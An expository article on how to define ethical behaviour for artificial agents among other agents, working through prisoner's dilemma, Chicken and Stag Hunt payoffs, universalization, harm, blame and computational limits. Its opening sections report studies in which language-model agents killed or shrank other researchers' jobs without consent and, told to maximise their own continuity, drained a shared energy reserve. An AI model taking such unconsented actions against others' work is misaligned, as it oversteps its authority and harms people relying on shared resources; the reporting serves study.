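# What Counts as Ethical Behaviour for Artificial Agents That Interact with Other Agents

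## The question and the games used to study it

Machine ethics is the study of how artificial agents ought to behave and how to build them to behave that way. An artificial agent is any program that picks its own actions in pursuit of a goal, from a ten-line game-playing script to a language model with access to a company's computers. Much of the field concerns how such agents treat people. A narrower problem arises when an agent shares a world with other agents whose goals differ from its own, and it has to choose between serving its goal and serving theirs. Moral philosophers, game theorists and computer scientists have proposed conflicting definitions of ethical behaviour for that situation.

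Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, built a case of this kind with current language models. Between four and sixteen simulated researchers each had an agent and a queue of jobs to run overnight. All the jobs drew on one budget of tokens, the units in which providers meter language-model use, and the budget could not cover them all. Each agent could submit jobs for its own researcher and could also shrink or kill other researchers' jobs. Agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max shrank or killed others' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times, and Claude Opus 5 never did. Sonnet 5, one of the tested models, also judged whether there had been consent. Runs with such takeovers usually ended with more valuable work completed than runs of the same scenario without them.

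Suppose one of these agents has an urgent job while another is spending the budget on something that could wait. Killing the second job may well raise the total value of the night's work, but it also takes something from the second researcher that they never agreed to give up. Is it more ethical to kill the job or let it run? This problem already exists outside the laboratory. In a blog post on the same experiments, Paliskara and colleagues list products in which several people's agents share a food order or a workspace, and say it is unclear how those agents should act for the group.

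Now suppose that the first agent leaves the other job alone only because the other agent could kill its jobs tomorrow night. It has cooperated out of self-interest. The central question here is whether that makes it ethical and, if not, what is missing.

### What "self-interested" means for a machine

Game theory uses "self-interested" more loosely than ordinary speech, where it means selfish. *Multiagent Systems*, a textbook by Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), defines a self-interested agent as one that has its own description of which states of the world it likes and acts to bring them about. Those states can include good things happening to others. A program whose only goal is to feed strangers is self-interested in this sense, as long as it acts on that goal and gives other agents' goals no weight of their own.

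A machine gets its goal from outside, sometimes through a written instruction. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) told language-model agents to maximise their own operational continuity and let four of them draw on a shared energy reserve. On average, the agents ran the reserve down below the level at which it renews fastest within five to seven rounds. This cut their own later supply, which shows that an agent with a selfish goal can pursue it badly. In other systems the goal is a reward during training, such as one point for each apple collected. The agents in the token-budget experiment had no stake of their own. Each worked for a researcher, and the conflict between them came from their users' conflicting wishes.

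So a self-interested machine need not be selfish, at least by definition. The moral difficulty is that an agent devoted wholly to one person's legitimate business can still treat everyone else as an obstacle. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a related weakness in current agents, which work together efficiently when they can use one another as tools but struggle when the others are lasting peers with goals of their own.

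### Three games

To compare definitions, researchers reduce such situations to games between two agents with two moves each. An agent cooperates when it acts for joint benefit at some risk or loss to itself, and defects when it takes the privately safer or more profitable option. Four payoffs describe the game. Each agent gets R (reward) when both cooperate and P (punishment) when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets T (temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). Work on language-model agents, such as *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), still uses these terms.

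The best-known game is the prisoner's dilemma. Shoham and Leyton-Brown present it through two users of one computer network. Correct software slows down when the network is congested, and defective software does not. If both run correct software, each waits one millisecond; if both run defective software, each waits three. A user of defective software facing a user of correct software waits for nothing, and the other waits four. Any payoffs in the order T > R > P > S give the same game. With 5, 3, 1 and 0 it looks like this, the row agent's payoff first:

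| Prisoner's dilemma | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Chicken is named after two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. A version of it can arise in a hospital ward. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) describes how monitors, infusion pumps and ventilators from different makers may have to share one wireless channel. Suppose that two devices can each transmit at a reduced rate or at full rate. If only one transmits at full rate, it gains and the other still gets a little data through, but if both do, nothing gets through.

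| Chicken | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together. A hunter who chases hares instead does fairly well if the other doesn't, but badly if both chase the same hares. A hunter left waiting for the stag alone gets nothing.

| Stag Hunt | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
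|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The games differ in why an agent would defect. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) measures greed, the incentive to exploit a cooperator, as T − R, and fear, the incentive to avoid being exploited, as P − S. An agent's motive to defect is greed in Chicken, fear in the Stag Hunt, and both in the prisoner's dilemma.

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) counts a game as a social dilemma only if, among other conditions, 2R > T + S, so that mutual cooperation pays more than an even chance of exploiting or being exploited. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018) keeps the temptation in its version of Chicken low to meet this condition. In the version of Chicken used here, both sides of the inequality equal 6, so the game is exactly on the border. This is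 useful because the even split of 3 and 3 has the same total as the lopsided 5 and 1, so a definition that includes fairness can distinguish them but one based only on total payoff cannot.

The numbers in these matrices are payoffs in the game, before any moral adjustment. A designer can build an agent to pursue a different goal, such as maximising the sum of both agents' payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is then worth 6 to the agent if its partner cooperates and 5 if its partner defects, while defecting is worth 5 and 2 respectively. The agent should therefore cooperate whatever its partner does, and it no longer faces a dilemma. However, a partner that counts only its own payoff can still exploit it by defecting and earn 5 every time.

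### Equilibrium, Pareto improvement and repetition

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. Self-interested agents may settle there, but that does not make the outcome good. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one agent better off and none worse off. In the games above, agents can be in an equilibrium even though a Pareto improvement is possible.

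| Game | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | Equilibria | Outcomes that allow no Pareto improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 1 | Both defect | All except both defecting |
| Chicken | 2 | −1 | One defects, the other cooperates (either way round) | All except both defecting |
| Stag Hunt | −2 | 1 | Both cooperate; both defect | Both cooperating |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is also the only outcome from which both agents could do better. The last column also shows that exploitation, with payoffs of 5 and 0, allows no Pareto improvement, because raising the victim's payoff always lowers the exploiter's. A definition of ethical behaviour that required only Pareto improvements would therefore not rule out exploitation.

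Chicken and the Stag Hunt each have another equilibrium, in which both agents randomize and cooperate one-third of the time. An agent does better by cooperating in the Stag Hunt if its partner is more than one-third likely to cooperate, and in Chicken if its partner is less than one-third likely to. Cooperation in the Stag Hunt can therefore be mere prudence among agents that trust each other, while in Chicken it can be giving in to a bully. A single prisoner's dilemma is the only one of these games in which cooperating always leaves an agent worse off than it would otherwise have been.

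Repeated interaction can affect whether agents cooperate. Shoham and Leyton-Brown summarise what theory predicts for the network users. Rational users who play once will defect, even if they talk beforehand. They will also defect if they play a known number of rounds, since nobody has a reason to cooperate in the last round, hence none in the round before it, and so on back to the start. If the number of rounds is infinite or uncertain, cooperation becomes possible, provided that the continuation probability δ, the chance of another round, is high enough.

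The most famous strategy for repeated play is tit for tat, which won the computer tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. In the prisoner's dilemma, two tit-for-tat agents each earn 3 per round. Against a partner that always defects, tit for tat gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each later round, while the partner gets 5 and then 1, so tit for tat never falls more than 5 points behind. Retaliating also raises its own payoff from 0 to 1. In Chicken, retaliating lowers its payoff from 1 to 0, so against a partner that always defects, tit for tat hurts both agents in every round after the first. The encyclopedia entry *Artificial Morality* points out that the repeated prisoner's dilemma has infinitely many equilibria, and that tit for tat is rational only if enough others play it.

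### Acts, dispositions and reasons

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, three agents might each face a partner that has never defected. The first cooperates unconditionally, the second plays tit for tat, and the third calculates in every round whether defecting would increase its payoff, and so far has found that it would not. All three have cooperated in every round, so they are equally ethical under any definition based only on acts.

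A definition based on dispositions judges each agent by what it would do in circumstances that have not come up. If the partner defected once, the unconditional cooperator would keep cooperating and tit for tat would retaliate. If the partner could no longer respond, the calculating agent would start to defect and the other two would not. Leibo and colleagues favour this approach for the technical reason that, in any situation that unfolds over time, cooperativeness belongs to an agent's policy (its whole rule for choosing actions) and cannot be seen in a single action.

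Two agents could both be disposed to keep agreements for different reasons, one because its designers made agreements binding and the other because it has worked out that a good reputation is valuable. In *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, Bench-Capon (2019) deliberately sets reasons aside, treating an agent as ethical if it behaves in a way that we would consider ethical in a human being. The designer does the moral thinking. This definition can be applied to machines that exist now, but it comes close to settling the central question by definition, since an agent that cooperates because it benefits from doing so counts as ethical for as long as it cooperates. Even someone who cares only about behaviour has cause to ask about reasons, because they help to predict what the agent will do once it no longer benefits from cooperating.

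The best-known classification of ethical machines is in the philosopher James Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). Ethical impact agents are machines whose actions merely have good or bad consequences, such as a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have safeguards in their design, like a cash machine that must pay out the right amount. Explicit ethical agents process ethical information and work out what to do when principles conflict, so they act from ethics and not just in accordance with it. Full ethical agents also have consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) allows that implicit and explicit agents may differ only in degree. Tit for tat is at most an implicit ethical agent, because it contains a rule with some moral appeal but no representation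 of why the rule might be right.

### Four tests for a definition

A definition of ethical behaviour should determine what counts as ethical in every game. "Cooperate if your partner will" fails to do this when two agents that both follow it play a prisoner's dilemma, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy it. Ties are a milder form of this problem, as when outcomes in Chicken are judged by total payoff.

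It also matters whether the definition protects agents that follow it from exploitation. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that always cooperates earns nothing against one that always defects. Some moralists would accept that loss, but a designer whose agent holds other people's money probably cannot. A population of agents that always cooperate also rewards whoever exploits them.

Any theory that bases ethics on reciprocity faces a harder test in protecting those who cannot retaliate. Tit for tat responds only to its partner's moves, so two agents playing it can cooperate perfectly while harming an outsider who is affected by their choices but has no move in the game. Even participants can end up in nearly the same position. In the token-budget experiment, a researcher whose agent is inactive has nobody to respond to a takeover. Paliskara and colleagues found that as teams grew from four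 agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6-sol.

Finally, an agent must be able to compute the verdict from what it observes. Tit for tat requires only the partner's last move. "Maximise total payoff" requires the partner's payoffs, which the agent may never see, in units comparable to its own. The units matter because, as Shoham and Leyton-Brown explain, multiplying all of one agent's utilities by 1,000 doesn't change that agent's preferences, but it can change which outcome has the highest sum. Definitions that refer to a partner's intentions require even more information.

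### What each kind of evidence can contribute

Philosophical argument can show that a definition of ethical behaviour contradicts itself or approves of something its own supporters find intolerable, but not how agents that follow the definition will fare. Theorems can partly answer that question, with certainty, for agents and games that meet their assumptions. Because they tend to yield many equilibria, they more often show what is possible than what will happen.

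Tournaments and simulations pit strategies against one another and record which do well. The outcome depends on which strategies take part, and *Artificial Morality* gives the standard objection to all simulation, that critics may have trouble finding the assumptions inside the program. In experiments with trained agents, researchers express a moral standard as a number and examine what the agent learns from it. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested several moral standards this way in the prisoner's dilemma, the Stag Hunt and the Volunteer's Dilemma, a relative of Chicken. Such experiments can reveal that a standard produces behaviour its author never intended, but they cannot show whether it was a good standard to choose, because the experimenters choose it themselves.

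Language-model agents are closer to the systems people use, but their behaviour is harder to interpret. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), every model cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma than in a public goods game, where agents decide how much to pay into a common pot. Moral conduct also varied with the story's framing and with the opponent. A cooperation rate from one game in one wording is therefore weak evidence of a disposition. Moor hoped to establish a machine's ethical competence by asking it to justify its decisions, but that test is less demanding now that language models can write a persuasive justification for almost anything.

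Experiments with people show how humans play these games and what they will tolerate from a machine. For example, most subjects will carry out a threat to punish unfairness even when doing so is irrational for them. Surveys show what people approve of, which is relevant to ethics but doesn't settle it. Observed cases, such as firms or programs that cooperate in ways that harm their customers, involve real losses to outsiders. However, these cases have no control group, and investigators often have to infer from the outcome alone whether the agents were cooperating at all.

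## Definitions based on outcomes, rules and harm

An agent can judge its own move without considering whether its partner is good. It might consider the move's payoffs, what would happen if every agent did the same, or whether the move leaves anyone worse off. Moral philosophers have debated these approaches for centuries, mostly with people in mind. Writing them as formulas lets us compare them on the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt. For simplicity, the comparison assumes that the agent plays once and knows its partner's move in advance.

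### Outcomes: the total, equality and the worst-off

A designer who judges acts by their consequences gives the agent a number to maximise. That number can also serve as a reward in training, as in Tennant and colleagues' experiments.

A utilitarian definition judges an action by the sum of everyone's payoffs. An agent that maximises this sum cooperates with everyone in the prisoner's dilemma, including defectors. Cooperating with a defector raises the total by 3, but the partner's payoff rises from 1 to 5 while the agent's own falls from 1 to 0. The sum doesn't reflect how payoffs are distributed. By the same reasoning, an agent in the token-budget experiment should kill another researcher's job whenever this raises the total value of the night's work, whether or not that researcher agrees.

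An agent that cares only about equality minimises the difference between the two payoffs. It cooperates with a cooperator and defects on a defector, since in each case the difference is then 0 instead of 5. However, it is indifferent between mutual cooperation, which earns each agent 3, and mutual defection, which earns each agent 1. The problem is worse in Chicken. Against a defector, the agent could cooperate and earn 1 while its partner earns 5, but it defects to make the payoffs equal and leaves both with nothing, which philosophers call levelling down.

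The agent could instead maximise the lower of the two payoffs, in the spirit of the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off. In the prisoner's dilemma, this agent makes the same choices as one that cares about equality. It cooperates with cooperators, which gives a minimum payoff of 3 rather than 0, and defects on defectors, which gives 1 rather than 0. Unlike the equality agent, it prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Two of these agents can still both keep defecting, because either one would lower the minimum from 1 to 0 by cooperating alone. For them, the game therefore has the same two equilibria as a Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

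The verdict is different in Chicken. When the partner defects, the agent itself is the worst-off party, and it gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. An agent that aims to help the worst-off party should therefore cooperate, and a partner that knows this can defect every time. Against a cooperator, an agent that maximises the total payoff has no reason to prefer either move, because both give the same total.

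An agent needs to know its partner's payoffs to apply the total, equality or worst-off standard. But all three are easy to extend to outsiders. The designer only has to include the outsider's payoff when the agent adds up the payoffs, compares them or finds the lowest.

Bench-Capon tests his agents on the fable of the ant and the grasshopper. In summer, each agent either works or plays. In winter, those who played will die unless a worker gives them its surplus food, which it would otherwise use for a feast. If only that winter's outcome counts, the worker should give the food away, because a life matters more than a feast. Bench-Capon objects that giving would condone the decision to play, and that a society in which agents generally observe norms may do better than one in which they don't. So even if acts and rules are both judged by their consequences, the best act may not be the one that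 the best rule requires.

### Rules: what if every agent did it?

Universalization means judging an act by what would happen if every agent in the same position did it. In the fable, everyone starves if everyone plays, so each agent should work. Bench-Capon concedes that this argument isn't decisive, since a community devoted to pleasure might prefer a short and merry life. An agent that universalizes still needs some measure of how good the imagined outcome would be.

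The economists Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, use the agent's own payoff as the measure. Let π(x, y) be the payoff to an agent that plays x against a partner that plays y. Their moral agent, *homo moralis*, maximises

(1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x)

The first term is what the agent actually gets, and the second is what it would get if its partner made the same move. The number κ, between 0 and 1, is the agent's degree of morality. An agent with κ = 0 is the selfish agent of standard economics, while an agent with κ = 1 does whatever would be best for it if everyone did the same. Alger and Weibull present the κ = 1 case as an application of Kant's categorical imperative, the principle of acting only on rules that one could will to be universal laws.

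Suppose such an agent faces a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma. If it cooperates, the actual and imagined outcomes are the same, so its utility is 3. If it defects, it gets 5 but would get 1 if both defected, so its utility is 5(1 − κ) + κ, or 5 − 4κ. Cooperating is at least as good when κ is at least 1/2. Against a defector, an agent that cooperates gets 0 but would get 3 if both cooperated, so its utility is 3κ. Defecting gives a utility of 1, so cooperating is at least as good when κ is at least 1/3.

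An agent with κ between 1/3 and 1/2 therefore cooperates with defectors and defects against cooperators. The moral reason to cooperate is equally strong in both cases, because the imagined outcome doesn't depend on what the partner does. The selfish reason to defect is stronger against a cooperator (greed, worth 2) than against a defector (fear, worth 1), so a lower κ is enough to make the agent cooperate with a defector.

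The odd range depends on these particular payoffs. If they were 4, 3, 2 and 0, greed would be worth 1 and fear 2. The agent would then cooperate with cooperators from κ = 1/2 but with defectors only from κ = 2/3, so between those values it would do whatever the other agent does. With the original payoffs, two agents with κ = 0.4 each want to do the opposite of what the other does, as in Chicken, so a modest degree of morality replaces one social dilemma with another.

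Alger and Weibull also let agents randomize, which makes behaviour change gradually with κ instead of jumping. By their formula, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two agents with the same κ always defect up to κ = 1/4 and always cooperate from κ = 2/3. In between, each cooperates with probability (4κ − 1)/(1 + κ), which is about 43% at κ = 0.4. Their paper also covers the hawk-dove game, biologists' name for a form of Chicken. By their result, the probability of defecting in the version of Chicken used here falls from 2/3 for selfish agents to 2/9 at κ = 1/2 and to zero at κ = 1.

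A fully moral agent of this kind and a sum-maximiser both always cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but they reach that choice differently. Alger and Weibull stress that altruism, aversion to inequality and concern for efficiency all depend on how payoffs are distributed, so the best move generally depends on what the partner does. At κ = 1, the agent can choose its best move without considering its partner's move or even knowing its partner's payoffs, which makes this standard much easier to apply than the sum. However, the standard ignores outsiders. Two sellers who each ask which price they would like both of them to charge will choose the price that a cartel would set, because π does not include the customers' losses.

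The economist John Roemer builds a theory of cooperation on the same idea. In a simple Kantian equilibrium, everyone plays the one strategy that each would most like all of them to play. *Kantian optimization* (Roemer, 2012) shows that in simple economic models, such as one where people overuse a common resource, agents who reason this way reach more efficient outcomes than agents who each take the others' behaviour as given. Roemer (2018) insists that this isn't altruism, because people in a shared situation cooperate as the best way for each to reach their own goal. A Kantian agent prefers mutual cooperation because it earns 3 instead of 1. It still pursues its own payoff but doesn't consider outcomes in which it defects and its partner cooperates.

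Roemer's equilibrium requires everyone to do the same thing. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre (2019) argue that this works well when each agent's effort simply helps or hurts the others, but fails when efficient cooperation means dividing up different tasks. For example, if one agent should write a program while another tests it, neither would prefer that both write.

An obvious repair is to universalize a more detailed rule, such as "do the task you are better at". This raises an old objection to universalization, that the verdict depends on how one describes the act, since everyone could follow any of several rules. Suppose that the temptation payoff in Chicken rises from 5 to 7. If the agent may universalize only single moves, it should cooperate, for a payoff of 3. If it may universalize a random choice between moves, it should defect one time in five, for an average of 3.2. If the game repeats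 and it may universalize "take turns defecting", each agent averages 4.

A real act can be described in even more ways. Few researchers would want every agent to kill other people's jobs without asking. Many might want every agent to kill jobs that are clearly less urgent than its own, and an agent with an urgent job has a motive to choose that description. The problem is hard to see in a two-move game because whoever drew up the matrix has already named the moves. The problem also affects attempts to train the standard into a language model, because someone has to decide what counts as doing the same thing in situations that have no matrix. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) describes one such attempt, with *homo moralis* as the standard.

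### Harm, and the choice of baseline

An agent could also be free to maximise its own payoff, provided that it harms nobody. This seems less demanding than maximising a total payoff, but it requires a definition of harm. Most definitions are counterfactual, meaning that they compare how someone fared with how they would have fared otherwise.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) illustrates why outcomes alone aren't enough. In its example, half of all patients with a certain disease die if untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both give an 80% survival rate, so an agent that looks only at survival rates has no preference. But the second treatment kills some patients who would have recovered on their own. The paper defines the harm of an act as how much better off the person would have been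 under some default action. This counts as zero in cases where they would have been no better off, and is then averaged over what might have happened. With no treatment as the default, the expected harm is 0 for the first treatment and 0.1 for the second.

Whether an act counts as harm then depends on the default. In one example, Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs. If the default is not to give them, she has failed to benefit him but hasn't harmed him. If she works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is to hand them over, and keeping them harms him.

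Harm in the prisoner's dilemma also depends on which action is the default. If the default is to cooperate, defecting on a cooperator does 3 points of harm, since the partner gets 0 instead of 3. Defecting on a defector does 4 points of harm, since the partner gets 1 instead of 5. If the default is to defect, defecting never does harm, and cooperating counts as a benefit to the partner.

Richens and colleagues also propose subtracting the harm, multiplied by a weight λ, from what the agent maximises. Consider a self-interested agent that does this, with harm measured against a default of cooperation. It will cooperate with defectors once λ reaches 1/4, but with cooperators only once λ reaches 2/3. Like *homo moralis*, it can therefore treat defectors better than cooperators, here because its defection harms defectors more and it gives up less by cooperating with them.

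*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) replaces the default action with a default level of utility. On its definition, an act harms someone if it leaves them below that level and if choosing it over some alternative caused this outcome instead of a better one. If the default in the prisoner's dilemma is 1, which is what each agent gets when neither cooperates, defecting harms a partner who cooperates, because that partner gets 0, but not one who defects and gets 1. These verdicts are plausible, and the agent reaches them without judging its partner's character. In Chicken, however, mutual defection gives each agent 0, and no outcome is worse. With that payoff as the default, even exploiting a cooperator would be harmless. If the default is instead the payoff from mutual cooperation, defecting always does harm.

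The two groups disagree about which kind of default is better. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare and terrible reaction in the patient. The doctor has harmed the patient, but if following the guidelines is the default action, Richens and colleagues' measure of harm is zero. Richens and colleagues object that a threshold treats only outcomes below a certain level as bad. Someone who steals half of a lottery jackpot harms the winner, even though the winner is still rich. Beckers and colleagues can answer that the default varies with context and that here it is the whole jackpot.

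Both groups regard this flexibility as an advantage. Beckers and colleagues note that failing to tip a waiter plausibly harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects a tip. Because of this flexibility, however, a definition of harm is not enough to determine whether it is wrong for an artificial agent to defect. Someone must first decide what the agent's partner was entitled to expect, and agents built by different companies may share no custom or contract on which to base that decision.

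A related idea is to preserve other agents' options, whatever they use them for, which is attractive when an agent doesn't know their goals. In a two-move game, the partner has two moves whatever the agent does, so merely counting options doesn't help the agent choose. If the agent instead considers the best payoff still open to its partner, it should always cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the partner can get up to 5 if the agent cooperates but only 1 if it defects. But the partner gets the 5 by defecting against a cooperating agent, so cooperation here preserves the partner's option to exploit the agent. This approach also needs a baseline. Killing another researcher's job removes one of that researcher's options, but so does spending tokens from a shared budget, and an agent that could never do this could never run a job.

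The table gives each standard's verdict for an agent that follows only that standard. "Either" means that the standard does not distinguish between the two moves.

| Standard | What the agent does | Prisoner's dilemma, against a cooperator | Prisoner's dilemma, against a defector | Chicken, against a cooperator | Chicken, against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Maximises own payoff + partner's payoff | Cooperate | Cooperate | Either | Cooperate |
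| Equality | Minimises the difference between the payoffs | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |
| Worst-off | Maximises the lower payoff | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| *Homo moralis* | Maximises (1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x) | Cooperate if κ ≥ 1/2 | Cooperate if κ ≥ 1/3 | Cooperate if κ ≥ 2/5 | Cooperate |
| Full universalization (κ = 1) | Maximises π(x, x) | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
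| No harm, default action: cooperate | Never leaves the partner with less than cooperating would | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| No harm, default action: defect | Never leaves the partner with less than defecting would | Either | Either | Either | Either |
| No harm, default utility: payoff from mutual defection | Never pushes the partner below that payoff | Cooperate | Either | Either | Either |
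| Options | Maximises the best payoff open to the partner | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |

The verdicts in the Stag Hunt are the same as in the prisoner's dilemma, except that *homo moralis* cooperates with a cooperator at any κ and with a defector when κ is at least 1/5.

### Blame, intention and shared losses

When several agents are involved, any of them may be able to argue that someone else would have done the same. Richens and colleagues imagine that Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost the clubs anyway, so simply comparing his outcome with and without Alice's theft shows no harm. Beckers and colleagues avoid this result by using a more careful definition of causation that can hold fixed some of what actually happened. Eve did not steal the clubs, and if that is held fixed, Bob would have kept them had Alice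 not taken them. Richens and colleagues also conclude that Alice harmed Bob, but they do so by ignoring any effect of her act that passes through Eve's decision.

That move isn't always appropriate. Suppose Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. Now suppose Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who cannot stop her, shoots him to spare him the pain. Richens and colleagues show that the two cases have the same causal structure, yet most people would say that Alice harmed Bob only in the first. They conclude that there are two measures of harm, one that includes effects through other agents' decisions and one that excludes them, and that we cannot tell from the causal structure alone which one matters morally.

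Harm is also not the same as blame, since an agent can do harm that it had no way of foreseeing. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) define how blameworthy an agent is for an outcome by comparing what it did with each alternative. They take the amount by which the act made the outcome more likely, written δ, and reduce it if the alternative would have been costly:

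blame = δ × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

The agent's degree of blame is the highest value that any alternative gives. N is a number larger than any of the costs, and a larger N makes cost less of an excuse. Suppose an agent defects although it is certain that its partner will cooperate. Defecting raises the chance that the partner ends up with nothing from 0 to 1, and cooperating would have cost the agent 2 points. The agent's blame is 0.8 if N is 10 and 0.5 if N is 4. The probabilities need not be the agent's own. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner point out that we judge a drunk driver by what the driver should have believed about the risk, and the same could apply to an agent that killed a job without checking whose it was.

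Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say, roughly, that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome. An agent that defects to earn 5 doesn't intend its partner's loss, because it would defect even if the partner were going to lose anyway. Likewise, an agent that cooperates purely out of self-interest, to keep a tit-for-tat partner cooperating, doesn't intend its partner's gain. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assign no praise for unintended outcomes, so by their definition this agent deserves none for what its partner earns.

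An agent can still meet this definition out of self-interest. If its partner retaliates whenever the partner's own payoff is low, whatever the agent did, the agent has to raise that payoff to protect its own. It then intends the partner's gain, but only as a means. So although the definition distinguishes an aim from a side effect, it treats an agent that values its partner's welfare the same as one that only finds it useful.

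A different problem arises when many agents together cause a loss that none could have prevented alone. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes a lake with 100 fishermen, where the fish will die out if at least ten fishermen overfish. Each correctly expects that at least ten others will, so they all overfish and the fish die out. No fisherman's choice makes much difference to the outcome, so the formula above gives each a degree of blame near zero.

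Friedenberg and Halpern solve this by starting with the group. They ask how much less likely the loss would have been if the fishermen had coordinated, for example by agreeing on fines, and how hard that would have been. The group has little blame if the fishermen had no common language, but a lot if an agreement would have been easy. Artificial agents that can message one another with almost no effort would often have little excuse for failing to coordinate.

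They then divide the group's blame using the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory. Each member's share is the average, over every possible subgroup, of how much that member adds to what the subgroup could have done about the loss. If the 100 fishermen are all alike and the group's blame is 1, each gets 0.01. Members who differ get different shares. In another of their examples, a committee of seven rejects a bill that needed four votes. One member who voted no thought the others were fairly likely to vote yes, and would have had to give up a lot to change her own vote. Given her beliefs, the group's blame is 0.39 and her share is 0.073. If she would have had to give up only a quarter as much, her share would be 0.120. A member with the same beliefs and as much to give up who voted yes still has a share of 0.022, because she could have helped to put pressure on the others.

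The Shapley value is the only method of dividing a group's blame that satisfies three conditions: the shares add up to the group's blame, they don't depend on members' names, and a member who contributes more to the blame of every subgroup never gets a smaller share. The first condition is open to dispute. Friedenberg and Halpern cite the philosopher Cooper, who compared a group to a stew whose flavour comes from the combination and not from any measurable amount of each ingredient. The law also sometimes departs from this condition by letting an injured party recover the full damages from any one of those responsible. An outsider who has lost something to a hundred agents may do far better by claiming the full loss from one of them than by claiming 1% from each.

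### How hard the standards are to compute

Applying any of these standards to a two-move game takes a few lines of arithmetic. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) examines what happens as problems grow, starting with the example of a salad bar. If each ingredient has a fixed value, a customer can choose the good ones in a single pass. But if an ingredient's value depends on what accompanies it, the customer may have to consider every combination to be sure of finding the best salad. With 30 ingredients there are more than a billion combinations, and imagining the taste of one per second would take about 34 years.

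An agent that wants to maximise the total value of a night's work faces the same problem if some jobs are useful only when others finish. A computer that checks a billion combinations per second could check every combination of 30 jobs in about a second, but would need more than 36 years for 60 jobs. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. Stenseke finds that most of the problems posed by the main ethical theories are intractable, especially if the agent must find the best answer rather than a good one. He concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

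Definitions of harm and blame can also be hard to compute. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that deciding whether an act did harm is intractable in general, though they expect the causal models that matter in practice to be small enough to check every possibility. Calculating one member's Shapley value requires considering 64 subgroups in a committee of seven, and about 6 × 10²⁹ in a group of 100 fishermen who all differ.

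These results are a limited objection because they concern the worst case and usually the exact optimum, while an agent may need only a good approximation. Bench-Capon also cites Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, who remarked that nobody should expect to carry out the full calculation before every moral judgement. People can evaluate conduct by a standard even if no agent could use it to decide what to do. The agent then needs a simpler rule for its decisions, such as never killing another researcher's job without permission. It can follow that rule with almost no computation, but the designer still has to work out whether following it would come close enough to what the standard requires.

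## Definitions based on how an agent treats good and bad partners

A standard such as total payoff applies to an agent in the same way whoever its partner is. Many people think the partner's record matters, because refusing to help a habitual cheat seems different from refusing to help someone honest. Aaronson (2014) turned this intuition into a definition in *Eigenmorality*, where a moral agent is one that cooperates with other moral agents and refuses to cooperate with immoral ones.

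The definition looks circular. To judge whether Alice is moral, we need to know whether the agents she cooperated with are moral. That depends on whom those agents cooperated with, which may include Alice. The philosopher David Gauthier's constrained maximizers, which cooperate with those they expect to cooperate, raise a similar puzzle.

### Breaking the circle

Aaronson, a computer scientist, had the idea as a student in about 1997, after seeing how researchers had handled a similar circular definition in web search, where a page is important if important pages link to it. That definition is enough to calculate each page's importance, and Google built its search engine on a version of the calculation called PageRank.

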